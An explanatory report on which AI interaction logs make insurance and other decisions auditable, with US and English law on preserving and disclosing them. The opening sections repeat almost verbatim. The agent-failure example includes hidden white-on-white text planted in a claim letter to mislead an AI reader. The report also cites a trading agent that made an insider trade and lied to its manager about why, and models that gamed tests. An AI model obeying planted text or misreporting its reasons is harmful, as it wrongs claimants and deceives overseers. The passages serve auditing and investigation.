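# Which interaction logs make AI-assisted decisions auditable after the fact

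## What is an interaction log, and what would an investigator want from it?

An interaction log is a stored record of the inputs, outputs, actions and timing of one use of an AI system. Insurers, banks and public agencies use AI systems to help make decisions that affect people, and some of those decisions turn out to be wrong. To find out why, courts, regulators and the organisations' own staff depend on what was stored at the time.

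Older decision software was easier to investigate. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that trade securities, notes that the rules for overseeing automated trading assume three things: the logic behind each decision is written down, the firm's own books hold the state of the system, and an approved version does the same thing whenever it gets the same inputs. Systems built on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce more text, break all three assumptions. Nobody wrote the rule by which such a model gets from a hospital letter to the word "deny", and the same letter may lead to a different word tomorrow. An investigator therefore can't explain the decision just by reading the program.

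### One model call

The smallest event worth logging is a single call to a model, in which software sends the model a block of text and the model returns some text. The block usually starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the deployer (the organisation that uses the AI system in its own decisions) or the provider (the company that runs or supplies the model). The user's input comes next, and may be a question, a form or an uploaded file. The software often also adds documents retrieved from a database because they look relevant. The model receives all of this as one continuous sequence, so a sentence deep in an uploaded file can affect the output, just as a sentence in the system prompt can.

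The sampling settings travel with the text. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. Suppose "deny" and "approve" are the only options, and "deny" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1 the software picks "deny" about 73% of the time, and at 0.2 more than 99% of the time. Someone who has the full text of a call but not its settings therefore can't tell whether a denial was almost certain or would have come up about three times in four. Another setting, the random seed, fixes the sequence of random draws.

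The model returns an output, sometimes preceded by written reasoning, which is text it produces while working on a problem. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) counts all of this as log material, along with metadata such as timestamps and error codes and, if the system can act on the world, the responses from its environment.

### An agent run, and five ways it can go wrong

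An agent is an AI system that works in a loop, choosing and taking steps with tools until a task is done. In an invented example, an agent handles an insurance claim for 30 hours of home nursing from a policyholder who has come home from hospital. The policy in force allows 120 hours a year and the policyholder has used 70, so 50 remain and the insurer ought to pay.

The insurer's agent starts with a model call containing the system prompt and the claim. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request to run something outside the model, in this case a search of the policy database. The model can't search the database itself, so ordinary code around it, which engineers call scaffolding, runs the search and adds the result to the text so far. A second model call, which now includes the policy, outputs a request for a calculator to work out the number of hours left. The calculator returns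 10. A third call produces a recommendation to deny the claim because it exceeds the remaining hours. A human adjuster opens the recommendation and approves it four seconds later, and the insurer sends the letter.

So the run contains three model calls, two tool calls and one human act, and the policyholder sees none of them. At least five things could have gone wrong:

1. The search returned last year's edition of the policy, which allowed only 80 hours.
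2. A letter in the claim file contained hostile text, perhaps white type on a white page, telling any AI system that the limit was 80 hours.
3. The agent had the right policy, but the model misread the claims history and counted 40 hours from the previous year, making 110 used.
4. The calculator was faulty. It received 120 and 70 and returned 10.
5. The adjuster did not read the recommendation.

The fifth cause can't produce a bad recommendation by itself, but it lets any of the other four through. Those four all lead to the same figure, 10 hours, and to the same letter, so a log entry reading "calculator returned 10" doesn't distinguish them. If the log also includes the calculator's inputs, an investigator can identify the third cause (120 and 110) and the fourth (120 and 70). The first two causes both send 80 and 70, so the investigator has to examine the text the model was given to tell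 them apart. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a database call that is logged without the query or the data returned, so nobody can recover what the call did.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and sorts causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered, and cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the agent handled these. The old policy edition, the broken calculator and the hostile text are contextual factors. Scaffolding that failed to filter out the hostile text is also a system factor, and the paper accepts that the groups overlap. The misread history is a cognitive error, a term the paper applies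 to observable behaviour without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

The adjuster doesn't fit easily into any of the three groups, because all of them concern the agent and its surroundings. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model does have a level for unsafe supervision. An investigation limited to the AI system would miss the one person in the story who could have stopped the denial.

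### Who holds the records

The records an investigator would want are probably split among several parties. The insurer, as deployer, probably has the most, because its code assembled the text, ran the search and put the recommendation on the adjuster's screen. The provider received the full input of every model call and is best placed to know which version of the model was used. If an outside firm operates the calculator, that firm may have the only record of how it produced the 10. The policyholder may have a copy of the original letter, and people who use agents directly also have records such as the permissions they granted and their account settings.

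Some of these copies don't last. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing, with some exceptions. If the insurer had that arrangement and kept no copy itself, the text of the model calls is probably gone.

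*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers of agents build in the capacity to log, and that deployers configure and protect the logs for their own setting. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the layer that coordinates them has to keep the trail of logs coherent, because responsibility can get lost when one agent hands a task to another. Nian and colleagues give the case of one agent that delegates a task to another, which then calls an outside service. If the log holds only the second agent's call, an investigator can see which agent executed the action but not where the task came from.

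### Reconstruction, replay and explanation

People who ask for "the logs" may have any of three aims, and a log that serves one may be useless for another.

Reconstruction means establishing from records what happened in a past run. Ren and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer can use the records alone to recover a single decision's inputs, the context the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. None of the studies of trading agents they reviewed recorded all five. For the nursing claim, passing the test would require the claim file, the policy text as retrieved, both tool calls with their values, the recommendation and a record of the adjuster's four-second involvement. Those records would be enough to identify whether the old edition, the hidden text or the broken calculator caused the wrong figure, without a theory of how language models work.

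Replay means running the system again on the recorded inputs to see whether the output is the same. It helps most with the misread claims history. If the model adds in last year's 40 hours on nearly every run, the insurer has a persistent fault that has probably affected other claims; if it does so once in fifty runs, the policyholder was unlucky. A different output is harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues point out that it may come from sampling, a changed input, or a new model version, since providers update the models they host. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that the original log was false.

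Explaining why the model chose as it did is the most ambitious of the three. The model's written reasoning is the least reliable evidence for this, though also the most tempting, because it reads like an account of the model's motives. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which a trading agent made an insider trade and then reported a false reason for it to its manager. Ezell and colleagues are more hopeful, because written reasoning can expose a false assumption or a bad plan. They note that OpenAI models wrote about cheating on tests before doing it, but they also warn that the text may not match the process that produced the answer. I think written reasoning is best used as a source of leads.

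## What is an interaction log, and what would an investigator want from it?

An interaction log is the stored record of what went into an AI system during one use, what came out, what the system did, and when. Insurers, banks and public agencies use AI systems to help make decisions that affect people, and some of those decisions turn out to be wrong. The court, regulator or internal staff who then have to find out why depend on what was stored at the time.

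Older decision software was easier to investigate. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of AI systems that trade securities, note that the rules for overseeing automated trading assume that someone has written down the logic behind each decision, that the firm's own books hold the state of the system, and that an approved version does the same thing whenever it gets the same inputs. None of these assumptions holds for systems built on large language models, which learn to produce text from huge quantities of existing text. Nobody wrote the rule by which such a model gets from a hospital letter to the word "deny", and the same letter may lead to a different word tomorrow. An investigator therefore can't find the reason for a decision just by reading the program.

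### One model call

The smallest event worth logging is a single call to a model, in which software sends the model a block of text and the model returns some text. The block usually starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the deployer (the organisation that uses the AI system in its own decisions) or the provider (the company that runs or supplies the model). Then comes the user's input, which may be a question, a form or an uploaded file. Often the software also adds documents retrieved from a database because they look relevant. The model receives all of this as one continuous sequence, so a sentence buried in an uploaded file can affect the output, just as a sentence in the system prompt can.

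The sampling settings travel with the text. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the only options are "deny" and "approve", and "deny" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "deny" about 73% of the time, and at 0.2, more than 99% of the time. Another setting, the random seed, fixes the sequence of random draws. Someone who has the full text of a call but not its settings therefore can't tell whether a denial was nearly certain or had about a three in four chance.

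The model returns an output, sometimes preceded by written reasoning, which is the text it produces while working on a problem. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) counts inputs, outputs and written reasoning as log material, along with metadata such as timestamps and error codes and, where the system can act on the world, the responses from its environment.

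### An agent run, and five ways it can go wrong

An agent is an AI system that works in a loop, choosing and taking steps with tools until a task is done. In an invented example, a policyholder comes home from hospital and claims for 30 hours of home nursing. The policy in force allows 120 hours a year and the policyholder has used 70, so 50 remain and the insurer should pay.

The insurer's agent starts with a model call containing the system prompt and the claim. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request to run something outside the model, here a search of the policy database. Ordinary code around the model, called scaffolding, runs the search and adds the result to the text so far. A second model call, which now includes the policy, outputs a request for a calculator to work out the number of hours left. The calculator returns 10. A third call produces a recommendation to deny the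 claim because it exceeds the remaining hours. A human adjuster opens the recommendation and approves it four seconds later, and the insurer sends the denial letter.

So the run contains three model calls, two tool calls and one human act, and the policyholder sees none of them. At least five things could have gone wrong:

1. The search returned last year's edition of the policy, which allowed only 80 hours.
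2. A letter in the claim file contained hostile text, perhaps white type on a white page, telling any AI system that the limit was 80 hours.
3. The agent had the right policy, but the model misread the claims history and counted 40 hours from the previous year, making 110 used.
4. The calculator was faulty. It received 120 and 70 and returned 10.
5. The adjuster did not read the recommendation.

The adjuster's lapse can't produce a bad recommendation by itself, but it lets any of the other faults through. Those faults all lead to the same figure, 10 hours, and the same letter, so a log entry reading "calculator returned 10" doesn't distinguish them. If the log also records the calculator's inputs, an investigator can identify the misread history (120 and 110) and the broken calculator (120 and 70). The old edition and the hostile text both produce inputs of 80 and 70, so the investigator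 needs the text that the model received to tell them apart. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a database call whose log entry omits both the query and the data returned, so nobody can recover what the action was.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) draw on accident investigation in fields such as aviation to sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered, and cognitive errors are visible flaws in how it handled them. The old policy edition, the broken calculator and the hostile text are contextual factors. Scaffolding that failed to filter out the hostile text is a system factor, and Ezell and colleagues accept that the groups overlap. The misread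 history is a cognitive error, a term they use for observable behaviour without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

The adjuster doesn't fit easily into any of these groups, because they all concern the agent and its surroundings. But the aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite has a level for unsafe supervision. Investigators who looked only at the AI system would miss the one person who could have stopped the denial.

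### Who holds the records

No single party is likely to have everything. The insurer, as deployer, probably has the most, because its code assembled the text, ran the search and put the recommendation on the adjuster's screen. The provider received the full input of every model call and is best placed to know which version of the model answered. If an outside firm operates the calculator, that firm may have the only record of how the calculator reached 10. The policyholder may have a copy of the original letter. People who use agents directly also have the permissions they granted and their account settings.

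Some of these copies don't last. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing, with some exceptions. Under that arrangement, if the insurer also kept no copy, the text of the model calls is probably gone.

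*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers of agents build in the capacity to log, and that deployers configure and protect the logs for their own setting. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the layer that coordinates them has to keep the trail coherent, because responsibility can otherwise get lost in a handover. Nian and colleagues describe one agent that delegates a task to another, which then calls an outside service. If the log holds only the second agent's call, an investigator can see which agent executed the action but not where the task came from.

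### Reconstruction, replay and explanation

People who ask for "the logs" may have any of three aims, and a log that serves one aim may be useless for another.

Reconstruction means establishing from records what happened in a past run. Ren and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer, using the records alone, can recover a single decision's inputs, the context the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. None of the trading-agent studies they reviewed recorded all five. For the nursing claim, passing the test would require the claim file, the policy text as retrieved, both tool calls with their values, the recommendation and the adjuster's four-second intervention. Those records would be enough to identify the old edition, the hidden text or the broken calculator as the likely source of the wrong figure, without a theory of how language models work.

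Replay means running the system again on the recorded inputs to see whether it produces the same output. It helps most with the misread claims history. If the model adds in last year's 40 hours on nearly every run, the insurer's system has a persistent fault that has probably affected other claims. If it does so once in fifty runs, the error is a rare one that happened to fall on this policyholder. A different output is harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues point out that the difference may come from sampling, a changed input, or a new model version, since providers update the models they host. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that the original log was false.

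Explaining why the model chose as it did is the most ambitious aim, and the model's written reasoning is weak evidence for it, even though it reads like an account of the model's motives. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which a trading agent made an insider trade and then reported a false reason for it to its manager. Ezell and colleagues see more use in written reasoning because it can expose a false assumption or a bad plan. They note that OpenAI models wrote about gaming their tasks before doing it, but they too warn that the text may not match the process that produced the answer. It is safest to treat written reasoning as a source of leads. An investigator can check the phrase "110 hours used" against the calculator call, for example, but may find nothing else in the log to test a remark that the care seemed unnecessary.

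### Discovery, spoliation and adverse inference

In a US lawsuit, discovery is the stage in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The federal rules limit it to material that bears on a claim or defence and is proportionate to the case, considering factors such as the stakes, the cost and each side's access to the information. In *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates advises companies that these ordinary rules cover prompts, outputs and activity logs, and that some of the logs may be stored on other companies' platforms.

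Spoliation is the loss, destruction or alteration of evidence that a party should have preserved. The definition in *West v. Goodyear* (1999), which Coastal Carolina University's *Spoliation* quotes, covers reasonably foreseeable lawsuits as well as those already under way. An insurer that lets its logs expire after a letter from the policyholder's lawyer is therefore taking a risk, even if nobody has sued yet.

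An adverse inference is a legally permitted or required conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has limited this inference for electronic records in US federal courts to cases where the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. Several federal appeals courts had previously accepted negligence as enough, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*.

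### What a court, a regulator and an internal reviewer each need

A court wants evidence relevant to the claim before it, which may have little to do with how a model works. *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2026), a real case in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, resembles the nursing example. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and naviHealth, a company it acquired, used an AI program called nH Predict to deny coverage for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth disputes that the program makes coverage decisions. The surviving claims are contract claims, based on insurance documents that said clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions.

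In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on the design, purpose and use of the nH Predict program, and the records and membership of the internal board that reviewed it. The court refused to give the plaintiffs the program's source code, data and rules. It did let them seek documents dating back to January 2017, two and a half years before UnitedHealth says it began using the program, because a change in the company's practices could itself be evidence. For a legal claim like this one, a record that the adjuster spent four seconds might be more important evidence than anything the model wrote.

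Regulators tend to look at the company as a whole. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate, drafted a questionnaire titled *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluations*. Insurers use it to report how many AI models they have in each area of business, who governs them, the limitations and last test date of each high-risk model, and their sources of data. None of the exhibits requires the log of an individual claim, so an insurer could complete them all and still be unable to say why it turned down a particular policyholder. *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, from the law firm Fenwick, describes a pilot running from March to September 2026. In August the regulators renamed the document the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which PYMNTS, in *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, described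 as a common way to gather evidence that creates no new law.

The insurer's own reviewer starts from that one denial and has to trace it back to its cause, then find every other decision the cause affected. If last year's policy was in the database for three weeks, the reviewer needs the retrieval records for every claim in those weeks, because complaints alone would not reveal all the affected decisions. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which the typical successful attack on a trading agent lost no money, so anyone who investigated only the losses would have missed corrupted decisions.

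## When does the law require existing AI logs to be preserved?

Federal court rules in the United States require a company to keep relevant AI logs once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. Until then, it can delete logs on a routine schedule unless another law or a contract requires it to keep them. How much of a bad decision anyone can reconstruct may therefore depend on how long the company normally keeps its logs and how soon it anticipates a lawsuit.

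Suppose the agent in the home-nursing example ran on 2 March. The provider deletes its copy of the model calls after 30 days, on 1 April, and the insurer deletes its own logs after 90 days, on 31 May. The insurer receives a letter from the policyholder's lawyer on 20 April.

### When the duty begins

The usual starting point is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment discrimination case against the bank UBS. The law firm Kilpatrick's guide, *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, quotes the 2003 decision at length. Under that decision, a party that reasonably anticipates litigation must suspend routine deletion and issue a litigation hold, an instruction to keep relevant evidence. The duty covers unique evidence that the party knows or should know is relevant, or that the other side is likely to request. In 2004 the court sanctioned UBS for failing to preserve relevant emails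 even after its lawyers warned it.

A demand letter, a subpoena or an order opening an investigation can trigger the duty to preserve logs, as can facts that should make the company realise a claim is coming.

In the nursing example, the lawyer's letter starts the duty to preserve logs on 20 April at the latest, and the insurer then has 41 days to stop its own log store from deleting the record of the run. The provider's copy was deleted 19 days before the letter, so its loss probably doesn't breach the duty. That would change if the policyholder had phoned on 25 March and threatened to sue, because the provider still had the text then. It is harder to say whether a complaint without a threat to sue starts the duty. Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, treats the starting date as a question of context that no precise rule can settle. An insurer that rejects thousands of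 claims can't reasonably expect a lawsuit over each one, but it may have to expect one when a policyholder keeps contesting a claim.

### Which records the duty covers

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party request electronically stored information in any medium from which it can be obtained, with no exception for AI. Kilpatrick found no court that had set a special preservation standard for AI records. So a party can request the policy text that the search returned, the numbers sent to the calculator and the time of the adjuster's approval, if they were stored.

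The request must concern information in the other party's "possession, custody, or control". Control includes anything the party has a legal right or the practical ability to obtain, even if it sits on another company's servers. *Subject to Inquiry* argues that a contractual right to export data from an AI vendor, or the ability to ask the vendor to pause deletion, may be enough to establish control. But it accepts that courts may see a company that licenses an AI tool as further removed from the data than the tool's maker. The best-known preservation order, which required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations in 2025, was against a maker rather than a licensee.

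If the nursing insurer's contract lets it download its model calls for 30 days, it probably controls them for that period. Under zero data retention, the provider would have no records for the insurer to control. If the insurer has no right to see the internal records of the outside firm that runs the calculator, the policyholder may have to subpoena that firm directly.

Proportionality also limits which logs a party must produce. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in language models, and the defendants asked for every prompt and output from ChatExplorer, an internal tool through which Times staff use OpenAI's models. The Times said it would have to check each of the more than 80,000 entries for communications with lawyers and for material covered by the reporter's privilege. At one minute an entry, the review would take about 1,333 hours and cost roughly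 $1 million at $750 an hour. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) refused the request in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* because the logs were irrelevant, and added that it would have been disproportionate even if they were relevant.

The defendants had argued that the same logs would fit in a spreadsheet of under 2 gigabytes. Both sides could be right, since the million dollars was the cost of reading the logs, while storing them costs very little. This part of the ruling therefore gives little support to a company that wants to delete its logs. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What “AI Discovery” Means* (2025) concludes that preservation should be targeted at the people, tools and issues in dispute. It also warns that preservation is a separate obligation, even for a party that expects to object to handing the material over.

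An insurer could hardly argue that preserving the log of one nursing claim is disproportionate, because the log is only a few pages long. If last year's policy was in the database for three weeks and a lawyer sues on behalf of everyone affected, the insurer could reasonably offer a sample of the claims from those weeks. The insurer would still be wise to keep the logs of all the claims until the court has ruled on the sample.

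### What a court considers once a log is gone

Rule 37(e) governs the loss of electronically stored information. It builds on the older duty to preserve and doesn't create a new one. A court can act under it only if a party should have kept the information, the information was lost because that party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and further discovery can't restore or replace it. If the loss has also prejudiced the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".

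Whether a party should have kept a log depends on the log's relevance as well as on timing. The Times lost about five months of ChatExplorer logs, from November 2023 to March 2024, but did not have to keep them because they were not relevant. The newspaper's in-house lawyers had ordered a hold, but the employee responsible for it believed that a one-year retention policy already covered the logs, when the actual period was 90 days. After finding the mistake, the Times moved the logs to storage that keeps data for 360 days and copied them to a second store that keeps data for ten years.

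OpenAI asked to question a Times representative under oath for four hours about this. Wang refused, holding that Rule 37(e) did not apply to the loss of irrelevant logs. The copyright dispute was about what the defendants had done with the newspaper's articles, so journalists' use of a chatbot was irrelevant. Wang cited a 2022 ruling in an antitrust case against the coffee company Keurig, which requires the party complaining of a loss to show that the missing information would have supported its own claim, not just that it was probative. OpenAI had not yet asked for sanctions, so the ruling does not approve the way the Times ran its litigation hold.

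That ruling would be little help to the nursing insurer, because the log of 2 March records the disputed decision and would show whether anybody reviewed it.

A log missing from one place may also still exist in another. In litigation involving Martin Shkreli, the former drug company executive, the plaintiffs complained about missing data from a company phone. According to FBT Gibbons' *Pharma Bro Avoids the Most Serious Adverse Inference Sanction for Spoliating Evidence*, the court found no proof that the data was gone and ordered the company to search its iCloud backup. Software teams often copy logs into backups, monitoring tools and debugging files, so the nursing insurer should look there before it tells a court that nothing survives.

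Several parties have failed to take reasonable steps because they did not stop automatic deletion in time. Sidley, another law firm, describes a New York case in which a company whose system deleted emails after 90 days did not extend its litigation hold to two employees until 93 days after the suit began. In *Charlestown Capital Advisors LLC v. Acero Junction Inc* (2020), one side picked out an executive's relevant emails for its lawyer to review, then lost them because it had unwittingly stored them on Google's servers for only 15 days. In a Delaware Court of Chancery case, a hedge fund trader received a hold but never changed a phone setting that deleted texts after 30 days.

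This kind of mistake seems especially likely with AI logs, because the people who receive a hold often can't carry it out. Even if the nursing insurer sent a sound notice to the adjuster and every claims manager, the log store would still delete the run on 31 May unless somebody told the engineers. Kilpatrick advises companies to name AI prompts, outputs and metadata in the notice, check each platform's default retention period, and export records from public chatbots before they expire.

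A company that leaves preservation to its vendor also risks sanctions if the vendor deletes data. Law360's *Allianz Affiliate Hit With Sanctions Over Data Spoliation* reported that in September 2026 a federal court in New York sanctioned a Bermuda-based affiliate of the insurer Allianz after its software vendor accidentally deleted relevant data. The affiliate was pursuing an arbitration against a subsidiary of the energy company Enel over a financial contract called a proxy revenue swap.

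### Can something else stand in for the log?

Lost emails can often be replaced because the person at the other end has a copy. Sidley's *DoubleLine Capital LP v. Odebrecht Finance Ltd* describes a case in which a magistrate judge found that nothing could replace the lost data. The defendants had destroyed the encryption keys to a secret accounting system that tracked bribes. They suggested that employees might have emailed some of the information to one another, or that another copy of the system might exist, but the judge gave these possibilities little weight.

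A deleted AI chat may be closer to the email. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will ruled on a dispute over the game studio Unknown Worlds, which the South Korean company Krafton had bought for $500 million. Krafton owed up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough, and in 2025 it projected that a planned release would trigger a large payment. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, turned to ChatGPT after a colleague warned him that dismissing the studio's leaders for cause would not cancel the debt.

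At trial, Kim admitted deleting relevant ChatGPT logs, including that chat. But Kim had complained to the colleague in a Slack message that the chatbot was calling the payment difficult to cancel. Kim had also sent another executive a strategy that ChatGPT wrote a few days later, which included locking down the studio's publishing rights. Will found that Krafton followed most of the chatbot's recommendations and had no valid cause for dismissing the studio's leaders. *The CEO's Chatbot History At Trial* (Levine and Medina, 2026) points out that Will used Kim's queries as evidence of motive and pretext.

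The Slack message preserved the gist of one answer but not what Kim had typed to get it. It was useful evidence of what Kim wanted, but a summary like that would be much less useful in the nursing case, where the investigator needs to know whether the calculator received 80 or 120. The insurer can replace some of its log, such as the claim file, and the text of both policies if it archives old editions. It can't easily recover which edition the search returned on 2 March, or how long the adjuster had the recommendation open. Running the agent again wouldn't settle the matter, since a new run may differ from the old one.

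### Prejudice, and what a court can do about it

How much a missing log matters to the policyholder depends on the claim. To recover the cost of 30 hours of nursing, the policyholder may need only the policy and the claims history, which together show that 50 hours were left. The insurer owes the money whichever fault produced the figure of 10 hours, so the missing log matters little. If the policyholder claims instead that the insurer promised a proper human review, the record of the four-second approval could be the best evidence in the case, and losing it would be serious.

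The Keurig test could be hard for a policyholder to meet when a log is missing, because they have to show that a record nobody can read would have been favourable to them. Other evidence can help. For example, if the adjuster approved 300 recommendations that afternoon, the missing timestamp would probably have shown a short review.

Courts have some freedom in choosing a remedy. In the bribery case, *Doubleline Capital LP v. Odebrecht Fin., Ltd* (2021), the court let the jury hear evidence about the destruction of the keys but declined to order an adverse inference, because the plaintiffs had not proved the necessary intent. In the Shkreli litigation, the court barred Shkreli from arguing that there had been no contact with two employees, because the data that might have proved the contact was on the contraband phone. A similar order would suit the nursing case. If the insurer let the approval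 record expire, the court could bar it from arguing that the adjuster studied the file.

### The English rules

English law imposes a similar duty but is more explicit about documents held by third parties. The duty arises as soon as litigation is in contemplation and extends to documents that harm the party's own case (Lewis Silkin, *The duty to preserve documents*, 2026). A "document" is anything that records information of any description, so Lewis Silkin expects it to cover prompts, outputs, chat history and system logs where they are relevant. In the Business and Property Courts, a practice direction requires a party to take reasonable steps to stop agents and third parties from deleting documents held on its behalf. An insurer there would struggle to argue that it had no responsibility for its AI provider's deletion schedule. Where a loss has caused prejudice, English courts have imposed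 costs, drawn adverse inferences, ordered forensic recovery and, in serious cases, struck out claims or defences, without depending on a single rule like Rule 37(e). In *Provimi France v. Stour Bay* (2022), documents were lost under a retention policy because an in-house lawyer had misunderstood advice about what to keep. Lewis Silkin knew of no English case on preserving AI records as of August 2026.

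### When a party can keep an AI exchange private

A party that has to preserve an AI exchange may still be entitled to withhold it. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer to seek or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation and is strongest for a lawyer's own opinions. The agent's run on 2 March is unlikely to qualify for either, because it was ordinary claims business. The disputes so far have mostly been about what people typed into chatbots while they investigated or argued a case.

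Lawyers' prompts have strong protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California copyright case, lawyers had written ChatGPT prompts to test their legal theories. The court treated the prompts as opinion work product because they contained the lawyers' impressions of how to interrogate the system. Kilpatrick notes that such material is almost impossible to obtain. However, saying that a lawyer directed the work is not enough to protect it. In October 2025, the court in the New York copyright litigation refused to protect a spreadsheet of employees' prompts and outputs, supposedly made at the direction of in-house counsel, because it contained no legal advice and no entries by counsel.

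On 10 February 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results in cases involving people who had used chatbots on their own initiative. In *United States v. Heppner*, a securities fraud case, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled for the prosecution. After learning that he was the target of the investigation, the defendant, Bradley Heppner, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on possible defences, and agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Rakoff found no attorney-client privilege because Claude is not a lawyer and the privacy policy allowed Anthropic to train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. He also found no work-product protection because Heppner's lawyers had neither written the documents nor asked for them.

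In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) protected the ChatGPT exchanges of Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself against a former employer. He rejected the employer's request mainly because it came after the deadline. In the alternative, he held that Warner's material was work product. He wrote that AI programs are "tools, not persons", and held that using ChatGPT had not waived the protection because waiver requires disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one.

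The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Warner had no lawyer, and the civil work-product rule expressly protects material prepared by a party as well as by its representative. Attorney-client privilege is also easier to lose than work-product protection, because disclosure to almost any outsider can end it. So Rakoff could treat Anthropic as an outsider, Patti could find no waiver, and both could be right about the doctrine they were applying.

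The judges differ over whether material a client prepares without a lawyer's request counts as work product. Rakoff expressly declined to follow an earlier civil ruling from his own district that said it could. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) points to another civil case there, *Felder v. Warner Bros. Discovery* (2025), that reached the opposite result from *Heppner* on work product. Mondaq's *Three Courts, No Consensus* describes the decisions as an emerging split.

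The National Law Review observes that the question most important to companies is still open, namely whether privilege covers a client who uses a business AI service at a lawyer's direction. Rakoff left that possibility open, suggesting that Claude might then have functioned like a professional working as the lawyer's agent. Until a court decides, a claims manager at the nursing insurer who wants to ask a chatbot why the denial went wrong would be safer doing so at a lawyer's request and on a service whose terms keep the data confidential.

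A court may treat giving an AI agent access to files as sharing them. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that Alan Tillman, who was defending a trademark suit by Airbnb without a lawyer, gave an AI workspace linked to a ChatGPT account access to Airbnb's confidential files. Tillman argued that the files had never left the local drive, but on 2 December 2026 the magistrate judge found a breach of the case's protective order because its AI clause required written certification of safeguards first. The decision rests on that order and doesn't settle anything about privilege.

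A party can also lose protection for its work by relying on it. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit, music publishers planned to have their investigators testify about what Claude had produced. The court held in December 2025 that the publishers had waived protection for the prompts and outputs from their post-suit investigation, but it did not order them to produce those from before the suit. Anthropic had earlier asked for the settings too, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

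Expert witnesses now face a similar demand. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a federal ruling on the prompts an expert's team used to choose her documents. The court held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, which Rule 26 requires parties to disclose. Nobody had kept a complete record of them. If the nursing insurer's expert searches its claim files with an AI tool, the insurer will have to preserve a second set of interaction logs.

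## What happened when a court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations?

In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Eighteen months later, OpenAI and the news organisations suing it were still arguing about whether it had obeyed, and whether the conversations it handed over were a fair sample.

The dispute is part of the copyright litigation in which the New York Times lost its own ChatExplorer logs. The news organisations want to show that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for its users, and the best evidence is the chatbot's interaction logs, which the parties call output logs. Magistrate Judge Wang supervises discovery, and parties can appeal her rulings to the district judge, Sidney Stein.

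### The preservation order

The Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and wrote a month later to remind it to preserve its models' output. In January 2025 the news organisations asked Wang to order OpenAI to preserve its logs. OpenAI answered that it had no existing technology for keeping only the conversations that referred to their articles. Wang refused that month to order OpenAI to preserve all its logs.

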